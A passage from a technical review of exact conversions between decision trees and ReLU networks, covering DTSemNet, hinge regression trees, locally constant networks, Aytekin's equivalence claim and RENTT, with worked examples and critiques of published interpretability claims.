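|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cost | 24.1 | 39.6 | 119.7 | 189.2 | 264.2 | 374.8 |

Wider networks fitted the box better, and tuning the threshold improved the overlap with the true box without any change to the network. Kumar takes this as evidence of a trade-off between fit and complexity, but the evidence is weak. The figures give the complexity of the weights that training happened to find, which may be far above the minimum for the same function. A wider network also starts training with more weights, so its total complexity may be higher for that reason alone. The threshold comparison starts from a cutoff of 0, but the networks were trained to output 0 or 1 under a squared-error loss, for which 0.5 would be the natural cutoff. Some of the gain from tuning probably just corrects this.

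A second experiment, with ten features, measures how much computation networks of different widths need to reach squared errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. About half the inputs are in the box, so a network that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and only the 0.20 target requires the network to learn anything about the box.

### Does a low cost mean a readable model?

Kumar uses geometric simplicity, measured by this cost, as a notion of interpretability. This has some merit because a low cost limits the score's slope. A small change in the input then cannot change the score much, so an explanation of one prediction is more likely to hold for similar inputs.

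However, the cost is a poor measure of whether a person can follow a decision. A tree with the single test "x1 is above 3" is about as readable as a model can be, but its cost is infinite. A network with thousands of small weights can have a low cost even though nobody could work through it. The cost depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors, so a ramp across a weighted sum of forty features has the same cost as an equally steep ramp in one feature. If only the classification matters, multiplying the box score above by 0.01 cuts the cost to a hundredth without changing any decision.

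Kumar's theorems therefore show that a one-hidden-layer network with small weights cannot output values close to a tree's, not that accuracy conflicts with readability in Lipton's sense. This is useful to anyone who wants to train such a network with weight decay and read its scores as if they came from a tree.

### Trees whose output does not jump

ReLU units can be exact when the tree itself is continuous. Suppose a tree has one test and a linear model in each leaf, a on the left and b on the right, and the two models agree on the boundary. If the prediction is always the larger of the two, a single ReLU unit computes it:

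max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

The smaller of the two is min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Suppose T0 separates the constant model a = 2 from b = x1 − 1. Both models equal 2 at x1 = 3, and the output is exactly 2 + ReLU(x1 − 3), with no slab.

In *Hinge Regression Tree*, Li, Lin and Xu (2026) grow trees from such splits. At each node, the method starts with two linear models and assigns each training example to the one that predicts the larger value, or the smaller value for a min split. It then refits both models by least squares, moves the parameters some or all of the way towards the new fit, and repeats. The boundary is where the two models are equal, so it can be oblique. On a wavy test function, full steps collapsed to a single straight line and half steps cycled without converging, while steps of a tenth converged. If a node makes no progress, the method splits at the median instead.

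The trees have few leaves for their accuracy, but each leaf and each test uses all the features. The errors and leaf counts in the table below come from Li and colleagues, who took the CART figures from earlier work. The last column is a rough count of the numbers in each tree. It includes every coefficient for the hinge tree, and one threshold per test and one value per leaf for CART.

| Dataset (features) | Error, hinge / CART | Leaves, hinge / CART | Numbers, hinge / CART |
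|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (8) | 2.11 / 2.34 | 4 / 12.8 | 63 / 25 |
| Concrete (8) | 6.92 / 7.22 | 5.8 / 113 | 95 / 225 |
| Airfoil (5) | 2.63 / 2.75 | 25 / 479.8 | 294 / 959 |
| CTSlice (384) | 1.41 / 2.69 | 93.2 / 700 | 71,379 / 1,399 |

On Concrete and Airfoil, the hinge tree has fewer leaves and fewer numbers. On CTSlice, it has far fewer leaves but about fifty times as many numbers, and each of its tests puts weights on up to 384 features.

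Li and colleagues' argument that composing these hinges along the tree gives a circuit of linear maps and ReLU operations holds for one split, but not for deeper trees. When a node splits again, each child fits two new models to its own examples, and the parent's models then only route inputs. Nothing makes the two subtrees' predictions match at the parent's boundary. If the left subtree predicts 1.8 at x1 = 3 and the right one predicts 2.3, the output jumps by 0.5, and no ReLU network can reproduce that jump exactly. Nesting the hinges would also give a different function, because a ReLU circuit for max(L, R) outputs the larger of the two subtrees' predictions, whereas the tree outputs the prediction from the subtree on the input's side of the root test, even if it is the smaller one.

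The jumps between neighbouring leaves may be small. Li and colleagues prove that if the target is smooth and each leaf has enough well-spread data, a tree whose regions have diameter at most δ can approximate the target to within Cδ², where C is a constant. The outputs of two neighbouring leaves then differ by at most 2Cδ² at their shared boundary. This bound is useful mainly when the tree has many small regions, but a tree that a person can read usually has a few large ones.

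If the leaf models agree along every boundary, the whole tree is a continuous piecewise linear function, and a ReLU network can represent it exactly. A classifier does not meet this condition, because its leaves hold fixed labels and its output jumps between 0 and 1 where leaves with different labels meet.

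## Selecting the leaf exactly with ReLU units

A ReLU network can give each leaf a score that changes continuously with the input, and argmax then produces the jump in the tree's output by selecting the leaf with the highest score. This requires the highest score to always belong to the leaf that the tree would choose. Where two leaves meet, their scores cross, so the decision switches although neither score jumps.

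Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024), in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, construct such scores with DTSemNet, a neural network semantically equivalent to a decision tree. The journal version (Panda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoding and restates the proof. Unlike the ramp networks, DTSemNet has no steepness to choose, and its decisions are correct even arbitrarily close to a boundary.

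### The layers of DTSemNet

The network begins with the linear layer described earlier, which computes every test value z. For the input (5, 1) in the running example, the three values are 2, −1 and 3.

Each test then feeds two ReLU units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Unless z is zero, one output is positive and the other is zero. Their sum is always |z|, the margin by which the input passes or fails the test. For the input (5, 1), the three tests give the pairs (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0).

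The next layer has one unit per leaf, which adds up some of these outputs to give the leaf's score. Its weights are fixed at 0 or 1 by the following rules:

- If the path to the leaf goes right at a test, the leaf receives ReLU(z) but not ReLU(−z).
- If the path goes left, the leaf receives ReLU(−z) but not ReLU(z).
- If the test is not on the path, the leaf receives both, which add up to |z|.

The table shows what each leaf receives at (5, 1).

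| Leaf | From T0 | From T1 | From T2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | goes left: 0 | goes left: 1 | not on path: 3 | 4 |
| B | goes left: 0 | goes right: 0 | not on path: 3 | 3 |
| C | goes right: 2 | not on path: 1 | goes left: 0 | 3 |
| D | goes right: 2 | not on path: 1 | goes right: 3 | 6 |

Leaf D has the highest score, and it is the leaf that the tree selects.

Finally, the score of each class is the maximum of its leaves' scores. Class 0 has leaves A and C, so its score is 4. Class 1 has B and D, so its score is 6, and argmax picks class 1. Adding the leaf scores instead could make a class win just because it has many leaves. If A, B and C all belonged to class 0, their sum would be 10, which is more than D's 6. ReLU units can compute a maximum, as in the hinge formula earlier, so everything before the final argmax is an ordinary ReLU network.

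A leaf's score includes tests that are not on its path because, without them, a wrong leaf could tie with the right one. At (5, 6), the test values are 2, 4 and −2, and the tree selects C. If each leaf counted only the margins by which the input passes the tests on its path, C would score 2 + 2 = 4. Leaf B would also score 4, because the input passes T1 by 4, even though it fails B's condition at the root. With the other tests included, leaves A to D score 2, 6, 8 and 6, so C has the highest score.

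### Which weights can change

Training changes only the weights and biases in the linear layer. A tree with m tests on d features has m(d + 1) of them, so the example has nine. These numbers define the tests of an oblique tree. To convert a trained network back into a tree, one copies each unit's weights and bias into the corresponding node. The fixed wiring already determines which node leads where, so the conversion requires no fitting or rounding.

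The linear layer must be separate for each pair of ReLU units to keep describing a single test during training. If the input went directly into the ReLU units, with weights w for one unit of a pair and −w for the other, the network would initially compute the same function. But if each unit had its own trainable weights, gradient descent could change them so that they were no longer opposites, and the pair would no longer describe a single test. In DTSemNet, both units receive their input from the same z, so their inputs always remain opposites.

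The class labels of the leaves are also fixed before training. The user chooses a tree shape, typically a balanced tree, and assigns a class to every leaf. Panda and colleagues do this by ending every branch in a small subtree with one leaf per class. With three classes, that subtree has two tests. A tree of depth 4 then has three tests at the top and four copies of the subtree, giving 11 tests and 12 leaves. Every region defined by the top tests can therefore lead to any class. Gradient descent moves the boundaries so that the right inputs reach each leaf, without changing the leaf's label.

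### Why the highest score belongs to the right leaf

The proof is simplest in terms of a leaf's violation, the sum of the amounts by which an input fails the tests on the leaf's path. If the path goes right at a test, the input fails by ReLU(−z), which is zero if z is positive. If the path goes left, the input fails by ReLU(z).

At each test on its path, a leaf's score includes the amount by which the input passes and omits the amount by which it fails. The two amounts add up to |z|, so the test contributes |z| minus the failure. A test that is not on the path contributes |z| in full. Adding up all the tests gives

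sₗ(x) = Σᵢ |zᵢ| − Vₗ(x)

where sₗ is the score of leaf l and Vₗ is its violation. The sum covers every test in the tree, so it is the same for all leaves. The leaf with the highest score is therefore the leaf with the lowest violation. At (5, 1), the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6:

| Leaf | Failed tests | Violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T0 by 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | T0 by 2, T1 by 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | T2 by 3 | 3 | 3 |
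| D | none | 0 | 6 |

The leaf the tree selects has zero violation, because the input passes every test on its path. As in the sign-unit proof, any other leaf requires the opposite outcome at some node on that path. If the test value there is z*, the other leaf's violation is at least |z*|, which is positive unless there is a tie. Without ties, the selected leaf is therefore the only one with the highest score, so argmax picks it.

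The journal proof by Panda and colleagues contains a small error. It gives the gap between the winning leaf's score and a losing leaf's score as exactly |z*|, assuming that all other tests contribute equally to both. Leaf B is a counterexample. Its path separates from D's at the root, where the test value is 2, but the gap between their scores is 3. The extra 1 comes from T1, whose value is −1. D's score includes the full |−1| because T1 is not on D's path, while B's score gets nothing from T1 because B's path requires it to be positive. In general, the gap is at least |z*|. The 2024 proof has the correct inequality, and the theorem holds either way.

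### How far the winning leaf is ahead

The identity also implies that the selected leaf leads the second-best leaf by the smallest absolute test value on the selected path. If we reverse the outcome of one test on that path and let the tree continue normally, the input reaches a different leaf. The input violates only the reversed test on the path to this leaf, so the leaf's total violation is the absolute value of that test. The path to any other leaf also departs from the selected path at some test, so that leaf's violation is at least the absolute value of the test where it departs.

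At (5, 1), the path tests have values 2 and 3, so D leads the second-best leaf, A, by 2. The input would reach A if T0 were negative. At (3.02, 1), where the ramp network output 0.7 instead of 1, D scores 2.04 and A scores 2.02, so the correct leaf, D, is still selected, but by only 0.02.

*Random Hinge Forest for Differentiable Learning* (2018) had already used the same quantity differently. Its method assigns each leaf the smallest value of ReLU(margin) along its path, where the margin is positive if the input passes the test. This value is zero for every leaf except the one the tree selects, where it equals DTSemNet's lead. Since only one leaf is active, a program can follow the usual path from the root and track the smallest margin without evaluating the other tests.

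However, the output of such a tree is the leaf's weight multiplied by this margin. If leaf D had a weight of 1, the output would be 2 at (5, 1) and 0.02 at (3.02, 1), whereas a standard tree would return 1 at both points. The output is continuous because it shrinks to zero at every boundary. If leaves of one class have weight −1 and leaves of the other have weight +1, the sign of the output still gives the tree's class.

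### Picking the lowest violation instead

*Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses violations directly to select the leaf. Its ReLU units give exactly zero where an input meets a condition and a non-zero value where it does not. An argmin, which picks the lowest entry, then finds the only path with zero violation. By the identity above, minimising Vₗ is DTSemNet's rule with the sign reversed, since DTSemNet maximises a shared constant minus Vₗ.

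Taking the largest failure on each path instead of the sum would select the same leaf, because the largest failure is also zero only if the input passes every test. The sum affects how the other leaves rank, and therefore affects training.

For training, Mao and colleagues replace argmin with a softmin, which gives each leaf a weight proportional to e^(−αU), where U is the quantity to be minimised. A larger α concentrates the weight on the leaf with the lowest U. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, in proportion to the scores' exponentials. If U is the summed violation, the softmin weights equal the softmax of α times DTSemNet's scores, because the shared sum Σ|zᵢ| multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels.

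Mao and colleagues nevertheless group DTSemNet with trees that rely on a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with a hard function but treats that function as smooth when computing gradients. This is true of the 2024 version for regression but not of the classifier, whose scores have usable gradients without the estimator.

The violation form needs far fewer connections than DTSemNet. In a full tree of depth 10, each DTSemNet leaf receives one output from each of the 10 tests on its path and two from each of the other 1,013, which makes 2,084,864 connections with weight 1 across all 1,024 leaves. Computing the violations takes one connection per test on each path, or 10,240 in total. The violation form can use the same ReLU pairs, so the tests don't have to change, and it can keep argmax by using weights of −1.

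The violation form is also less sensitive to rounding. Adding up 1,023 test values can produce large scores that differ only slightly. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can erase a lead smaller than that. In the violation form, the winning leaf's total is exactly zero because every term is exactly zero, while every other leaf has at least one positive term. Rounding can therefore affect the decision only if it changes a test value's sign or turns the value into zero.

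### Ties and unbalanced trees

If a test on the selected path is exactly zero, both of its ReLU units output zero and neither direction counts as a failure. At (3, 4), T0 is 0, T1 is 2 and T2 is −2, so leaves B and C both have zero violation, and both score 4.

Panda and colleagues send an input to the right only if its test value is above zero, so their tree selects B. Argmax over the leaves also picks B if the leaves are numbered from left to right and the software returns the first of several equal maxima, as many libraries do. But if the network first takes the maximum for each class, classes 0 and 1 tie at 4 and argmax picks class 0, whereas the tree's answer is class 1. To match the tree on the boundaries, the network must therefore choose the leaf before looking up its class.

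Ties matter when a feature takes whole-number values. If x1 is a number of children, an input with x1 = 3 is ordinary, and T0 is zero for all such inputs. Ties are usually ignored because a boundary has zero volume, so an input lands on it with probability zero, but this assumes continuous features. Moving the threshold to 2.5 or 3.5, depending on which side these inputs belong to, avoids the problem.

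A more serious case is a test whose weights and bias are all zero. Its value is zero for every input, so neither direction ever counts as a failure. Any input that reaches the test therefore has at least two leaves with zero violation, and such inputs can fill a whole region. Mao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Panda and colleagues exclude it by requiring each test to have at least one non-zero weight. If only the bias is non-zero, the test sends every input the same way, so it is useless but harmless.

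This encoding handles unbalanced trees without special treatment such as the path-length biases of the sign-unit encoding. Every leaf starts from the same total and loses only its own violation, so a short path gives it no advantage or disadvantage. Suppose we remove T1 and merge A and B into a single leaf. At (5, 1), the total falls to 5, and the merged leaf, C and D score 3, 2 and 5, so D still leads by 2.

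### Regression needs a hard selector

In a regression tree, the network has to return the selected leaf's value, so the jump has to happen inside the model. Panda and colleagues place a linear model in each leaf and compute all of them alongside the tests. A hard selector then turns the leaf scores into a list with a 1 for the highest score and 0 for the others. The prediction is the sum of the leaf models' values, each multiplied by its entry in the list.

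Suppose leaf A holds the model x2, B the constant 4, C the model x1, and D the model x1 + x2. At (5, 1), their values are 1, 4, 5 and 6. The selector returns (0, 0, 0, 1), so the prediction is 6, as in the tree. The leaf models add (m + 1)(d + 1) trainable numbers. In this example, they add 12 to the nine used for the tests.

The same leaf selection can be used for several outputs. Panda and colleagues control a simulated lunar lander with two continuous thruster settings by putting two linear models in each leaf, one for each setting. For a fixed set of actions, they use the classifier and treat each action as a class.

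The prediction is exact, but the selector again gives the tests no useful gradient. To deal with this, Panda and colleagues used a straight-through estimator in 2024 and gradually reduced the number of active leaves in 2026. A classifier avoids the problem because training can use the scores directly, and argmax is needed only to make a decision.

### What the scores do not mean

Turning the leaf scores into probabilities with a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier, gives values that depend on how each test is scaled, even though the scaling has no effect on the tree. Multiplying a test's weights and bias by a positive number leaves its boundary and all its outcomes unchanged. For example, T0 could be x1 − 3 or 10·x1 − 30, and every input would take the same path. The table shows how rescaling changes the scores at (5, 1), with the softmax taken over the two class scores.

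| T0 multiplied by | A | B | C | D | Softmax for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 88% |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 24 | 95% |

The tree is the same in all three rows, but the apparent confidence in class 1 ranges from 55% to 95% and the second-best leaf changes from A to C. Multiplying every test by the same number preserves the ranking of the leaves but makes the softmax sharper or flatter, exactly as α does in the softmin.

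Scaling each test so that its weight vector has length 1 removes this freedom. Each test value is then the distance from the input to the test's boundary, and the winning leaf's lead is the distance to the nearest edge of its region. These distances still depend on the units of the features. The other leaves' violations, however, are not distances to their regions. At (5, 1), leaf B has a violation of 2 + 1 = 3, but the nearest point of its region is √5, or about 2.24, away.

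Even a true distance is not a calibrated confidence, which would mean that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. An input may lie far from every boundary in a region where the two classes are thoroughly mixed. The top score would then lead by a wide margin, but the tree would often be wrong. A more direct way to estimate confidence is to convert the network back into a tree, run held-out labelled examples through it, and count how many of each class reach each leaf. Rescaling a test does not change these counts.

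## Turning a ReLU network into a tree

The encodings so far turn a tree into a network, but one can also turn an ordinary ReLU network into an oblique tree that computes exactly the same function. The conversion is mechanical, and it has led to the claim that it makes neural networks interpretable. Whether it makes them interpretable depends mostly on the size of the tree.

### Activation patterns as paths

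The activation pattern of an input is the set of ReLU units that are on, meaning they receive a positive value, and those that are off. All inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear operations, so the network is a single linear function for those inputs.

To build the tree, we go through the units layer by layer and test at each level whether one unit is on. A unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the features, so its test is an ordinary oblique test. A unit in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier units, but the path to the node that tests it already fixes which of those units are on. Its input is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, with weights that depend on the path. After the last test, the path fixes which units are on in the whole network, and the leaf holds the linear function for that pattern.

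Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with two units. The second unit receives both features as well as the first unit's output:

z1 = x1 − x2 + 1
z2 = −4x1 + x2 + 4 if the first unit is off
z2 = −3x2 + 8 if the first unit is on

Both formulas for z2 come from the same weights. The second unit computes z2 = −4x1 + x2 + 4 + c·ReLU(z1), where c is the weight of the connection from the first unit. When the first unit is off, the last term is zero. When it is on, the sum becomes (c − 4)x1 + (1 − c)x2 + (4 + c). This equals −3x2 + 8 only if c − 4 = 0, 1 − c = −3 and 4 + c = 8, which all give c = 4.

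The tree has z1 at its root, a different version of z2 at each child, and four leaves. For the input (5, 1), z1 is 5, so the first unit is on and the second test gives −3 + 8 = 5. For (1, 3), z1 is −1, so the first unit is off and the second test gives −4 + 3 + 4 = 3.

The function at a leaf comes from multiplying the weights along the units that are on. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) works through a network with three hidden units whose output is −2.0a1 − 2.4a2 + 1.2a3 + 1.4, where a1 to a3 are the units' outputs. At (0.5, −0.5), only the third unit is on, and its input is x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2. The leaf therefore holds 1.2(x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2) + 1.4, or 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84. Both the leaf and the network return 3.5. Orfanos and Lelis prove by induction over the layers that the tree and the network agree on every input.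 *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023), a master's thesis on the same conversion, states that n units produce a tree of depth n with 2ⁿ paths.

A classifier needs extra tests to compare its outputs. Sun and Tsiourvas (2023), in *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks*, study networks that predict an outcome for each of K treatments and choose the treatment with the lowest prediction. In their two-unit example, when both units are on, the predictions are 1.5x1 + 2.5x2 − 1 and −0.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.5. The first is lower exactly when x1 + 2x2 < 0.75, so this becomes the last test on the path. Sun and Tsiourvas add one test for every pair of treatments, or K(K − 1)/2 tests. Orfanos and Lelis compare the outputs as in a knockout tournament, which takes K − 1 tests per path. With seven classes, this adds 6 tests instead of 21.

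### Locally constant networks

A ReLU network's output cannot jump as a hard tree's does, so Lee and Jaakkola use the network's activation pattern instead of its output. A table g assigns an answer to each pattern, so the answer is constant within each region and can jump at the borders between regions. They call this a locally constant network and prove, in two theorems, that locally constant networks and oblique trees represent exactly the same functions.

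**Every oblique tree is a locally constant network.** The proof uses a single hidden layer with one unit per test. A unit is on exactly when its test is positive, so the on/off pattern contains the outcome of every test in the tree. For each leaf, the table assigns the leaf's answer to all patterns that agree with the outcomes on its path. A full tree of depth T has 2ᵀ − 1 tests, so the layer needs 2ᵀ − 1 units.

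In this proof, the table does all the routing. For a full tree of depth 10, a table written out entry by entry would have 2¹⁰²³ rows. The theorem therefore establishes which functions are possible, but it does not give a practical encoding like the ones described earlier.

**Every locally constant network is an oblique tree.** The proof first rearranges the network to have one unit per layer, without connecting units that used to share a layer. It then tests the units in order, as in the two-unit example. The path to each node fixes the states of all earlier units, so the node has a single linear test. Each leaf receives the table's entry for the pattern of unit states along its path. A network with M units becomes a tree of depth M with 2ᴹ leaves.

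The tree can be much larger than the network. With 2,048 features, a network of 12 units, one per layer, has 24,654 weights and biases, including the connections between units. A full tree of depth 12 has about 8.4 million weights and biases in its tests.

This saving is possible only because the tests in the tree are not independent. Lee and Jaakkola show that if two paths of equal length differ in the outcome of a single test, the weights of the tests that follow them differ by a multiple of that test's weights. In their example, subtracting one version of z2 from the other gives 4x1 − 4x2 + 4, which is 4·z1. Geometrically, a unit's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, but the pieces on either side still meet there.

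The running example happens to satisfy this constraint, so two units can represent its three tests:

z1 = x1 − 3
z2 = 2 − x2 + ReLU(x1 − 3)

When the first unit is off, z2 is 2 − x2, which is T1 with its sign reversed. When the first unit is on, z2 is x1 − x2 − 1, which is T2. The table returns class 1 if the units are both on or both off, and class 0 otherwise. At (5, 1), z1 is 2 and z2 is 3, so both units are on and the table returns class 1, as the tree does.

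This works because the three boundary lines meet at (3, 2). If T1 were x2 − 2.5, the second boundary would have to jump from 2.5 to 2 at x1 = 3, and no connecting weight can produce that jump. The network would then need three units, one per test. Converting those units back by the second proof would give a tree that applies all three tests on every path and has eight leaves instead of four. So using the two theorems to convert a tree to a network and back can make the tree larger. DTSemNet, described in the previous section, avoids this because its fixed wiring preserves the original tree.

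A table has no derivative, so gradient descent cannot train this version. Lee and Jaakkola's practical version replaces the pattern with the derivatives of the units' outputs with respect to the features, and the table with a trainable function. The derivatives are zero when a unit is off and equal the weights of its current test when it is on. At (5, 1) in their example, the derivatives are (1, −1) and (0, −3), which identify the leaf just as the pattern does. Training starts with smooth units and gradually turns them into ReLU units.

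Lee and Jaakkola tested the method on predicting molecular properties, where tree-based models did well at the time. The features for the classification tasks were 2,048 yes-or-no indicators of chemical substructures. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The third column shows results for the better of two earlier methods for training oblique trees.

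| Data set | CART | Earlier oblique tree | Locally constant network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bace | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| HIV | 0.544 | 0.636 | 0.728 | 0.796 |
| SIDER | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.839 |

On a fifth task, a regression, the locally constant network had an error of 1.508, against 1.530 for the better of the other single trees and 1.256 for the forest. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that gradient descent could train much better oblique trees than the search methods of the time, but a single tree still did worse than a forest. Lee and Jaakkola trained a separate model for each of SIDER's 27 labels and Tox21's 12, so the comparisons on those two datasets are not between single models.

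The resulting trees were not easy to read either, because they could be up to 12 tests deep and each test could use all 2,048 indicators. When Lee and Jaakkola drew a 16-leaf tree for the HIV data, they showed only the largest weights at each node.

### The claim that networks are decision trees

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turned the conversion into a general claim. For a given pattern, the weight matrices multiply into one effective matrix that applies directly to the input. With two layers it is

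W2 · diag(s) · W1

where s has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Because the effective matrix depends only on earlier on-off outcomes, the network is a tree. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks and to any activation function. With a smooth activation, however, each node needs infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be useful.

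Aytekin describes trees as interpretable by design and presents the equivalence as a way to tackle the black-box nature of networks. The equivalence is correct, but it makes a network readable only if a person can read the resulting tree.

In Aytekin's first example, it is. A network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, but the conversion works in the same way. The full tree has 16 leaves. Many of them are impossible to reach, because once x is below −1.16, for instance, there is no point in asking whether it is below 0.32. Removing the impossible leaves reduces the tree to five intervals:

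| Interval | Network's output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the intervals in this table are lopsided, so the network has not learned the symmetry of the square function. The formulas also show that the network returns negative values for x² when x is between about −0.12 and 0.21.

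But this network has a single input, so every test is a threshold and every leaf is an interval. With more inputs and units, each path gets one test per unit, the number of leaves can double with each unit, and each test can mix all the features. Aytekin acknowledges the growth in leaves, noting that a first layer of 64 units gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches (about 18 billion billion).

Even a single path is hard to read. For a network with 54 features, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and seven classes, a path in the tree has 96 tests, each with 54 weights and a bias, and ends in seven linear functions of the same size. Following one decision therefore means reading 5,665 numbers, not counting the tests that compare the seven outputs. The whole network has 5,831. A person can understand one decision in a normal tree while ignoring most of the model, but here one path takes almost as much reading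 as the entire network. In Lipton's terms, the conversion does not make the model any more simulatable.

Aytekin also reports that the tree can require less computation than the network. For a network that separates two interlocking half-moon shapes, the tree uses an average of 8.2 multiplications and additions, compared with 25 for the network. However, the tree stores 39 parameters instead of the network's 15, and this gap can grow exponentially with the number of units.

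### Patterns that never occur

Aytekin argues that most of the branches can be removed to reduce the tree's size. Some patterns are impossible because their tests contradict each other, so removing them does not change the tree's output. Others are possible but never occur in the training data.

Geometry alone rules out enough patterns to keep the tree small only when there are few features. With two features, each first-layer unit defines a line, and 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 regions, so nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ patterns are impossible. With 54 features, the same kind of count rules out fewer than one pattern in 500 million.

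Real data occupy far fewer regions than are geometrically possible. In Lee and Jaakkola's network with 12 units for the Bace data, only 86 of the 4,096 possible activation patterns occurred among the training molecules. Sun and Tsiourvas found that the extracted trees were far more compact after they left out units that never switched on. They cite a 2019 study by Hanin and Rolnick that found surprisingly few activation patterns in deep ReLU networks.

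But a tree pruned of unobserved patterns is no longer equivalent to the network. In the Bace experiment, the test molecules produced 40 patterns, 11 of which had not occurred in training. About 8% of the test molecules had one of these new patterns, so a tree pruned to the training data would have had no leaf for them. The original network did about as well on these molecules (0.89) as on the others (0.84), though the comparison is rough because there were so few of them. Aytekin suggests treating such inputs as invalid if the application permits it, which may be sensible for a system that can refer a case to a person.

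### RENTT: measured sizes and extracted explanations

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) implement this kind of pruning in a program called RENTT. It runs the data through the network and builds only the branches that at least one example follows, rather than building the full tree and cutting it back. The table gives the size of the resulting trees.

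| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| Linear function of three features | 8 + 4 | 48 |
| Wine Quality | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| California Housing | 8 + 4 | 159 |
| Car Evaluation | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 units would have 8,191 nodes, so the pruning removes at least 95% of them. On every task, the tree and the network had the same accuracy or error.

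For the two simplest tasks, most of the tree's nodes come from the network rather than the problem. RENTT's tree for the absolute value has 39 nodes, although three would be enough (one test and two leaves). Its tree for a linear function has 48 nodes, although the function needs no test. The conversion gives every unit its own level and has no step that merges leaves whose functions are nearly the same.

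The Forest Cover Type data set has 581,012 examples, so its tree has about 13 nodes for every example. With 54 weights and a bias per node, the tree would contain roughly 420 million numbers, compared with about 31 million feature values in the data set. The network, which has the dimensions used in the path calculation above, has fewer than 6,000 parameters.

RENTT is much faster than ECDT, an earlier conversion program by Nguyen and colleagues. On three small data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. For ECDT, the exponents were about 19 and 8.7. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that RENTT could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Growth is this moderate because each example follows only one path, so the number of paths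 cannot exceed the number of examples. The largest of the three data sets had 1,728 examples, and more data can mean many more paths, as in the Forest Cover Type tree.

Monke and colleagues call the trees "too complex to understand" and note that a new input may need a branch that RENTT never built. RENTT can add that branch later, but only if the original network is still available.

They therefore use the tree to extract a simpler explanation. The linear function at a leaf gives each feature a weight, which they call its effect. Multiplying the weight by the feature's value gives its contribution to the output. Within one region, these contributions and the bias add up exactly to the network's output, before any final sigmoid or softmax. This useful breakdown does not require a tree, because the weights at the leaf are the gradient of the output with respect to the features, which any neural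 network library can compute directly.

Monke and colleagues treat these values as the ground truth and find that popular explanation methods disagree with them, sometimes by thousands of percent. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods define attribution differently. SHAP, for example, explains a prediction by its difference from the average prediction. For the absolute value function at x = 0.8, RENTT starts from 0 and attributes 0.8 to the feature, while SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and attributes 0.3. Neither is wrong, since both add up to the output of 0.8.

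Monke and colleagues also applied the same explanation methods to a network and its equivalent tree. On the Iris data, the values from a method called BreakDown differed by 226% between the two. BreakDown uses only a model's predictions, so two models that make the same predictions should get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Monke and colleagues suggest that such methods may be sensitive to the sharp decision boundaries of classifiers, but a more likely cause is that the two programs returned their predictions in different forms, such as raw scores and probabilities.

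RENTT's global explanation gives too much weight to regions with few examples. It averages the contributions within each region and then averages over the regions, so a region with one example counts as much as a region with a thousand.

### Small networks that control machines

The conversion is most useful when the network is tiny from the start. Orfanos and Lelis apply it to reinforcement learning policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. They train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how good the actor's actions are. Only the actor needs to be readable, so they keep it small but give the critic two layers of 256 units.

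In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain height. An actor with a single hidden unit gives a tree with one test and two leaves. In both the test and the right-hand leaf, the car's velocity outweighs the other terms. Orfanos and Lelis therefore simplify the policy to accelerating left if the car is moving left, and right otherwise. They checked this reading directly by running the simplified rule, which earns an average reward of 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original policy. A reward of 90 counts as solving the problem.

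A single unit does not always give such a clear rule. For balancing a pendulum, Orfanos and Lelis trained a one-unit actor that sets the coefficients of a standard type of controller. Its test is

7.78 − 15.7x − 21.7y − 8.48v ≤ 0

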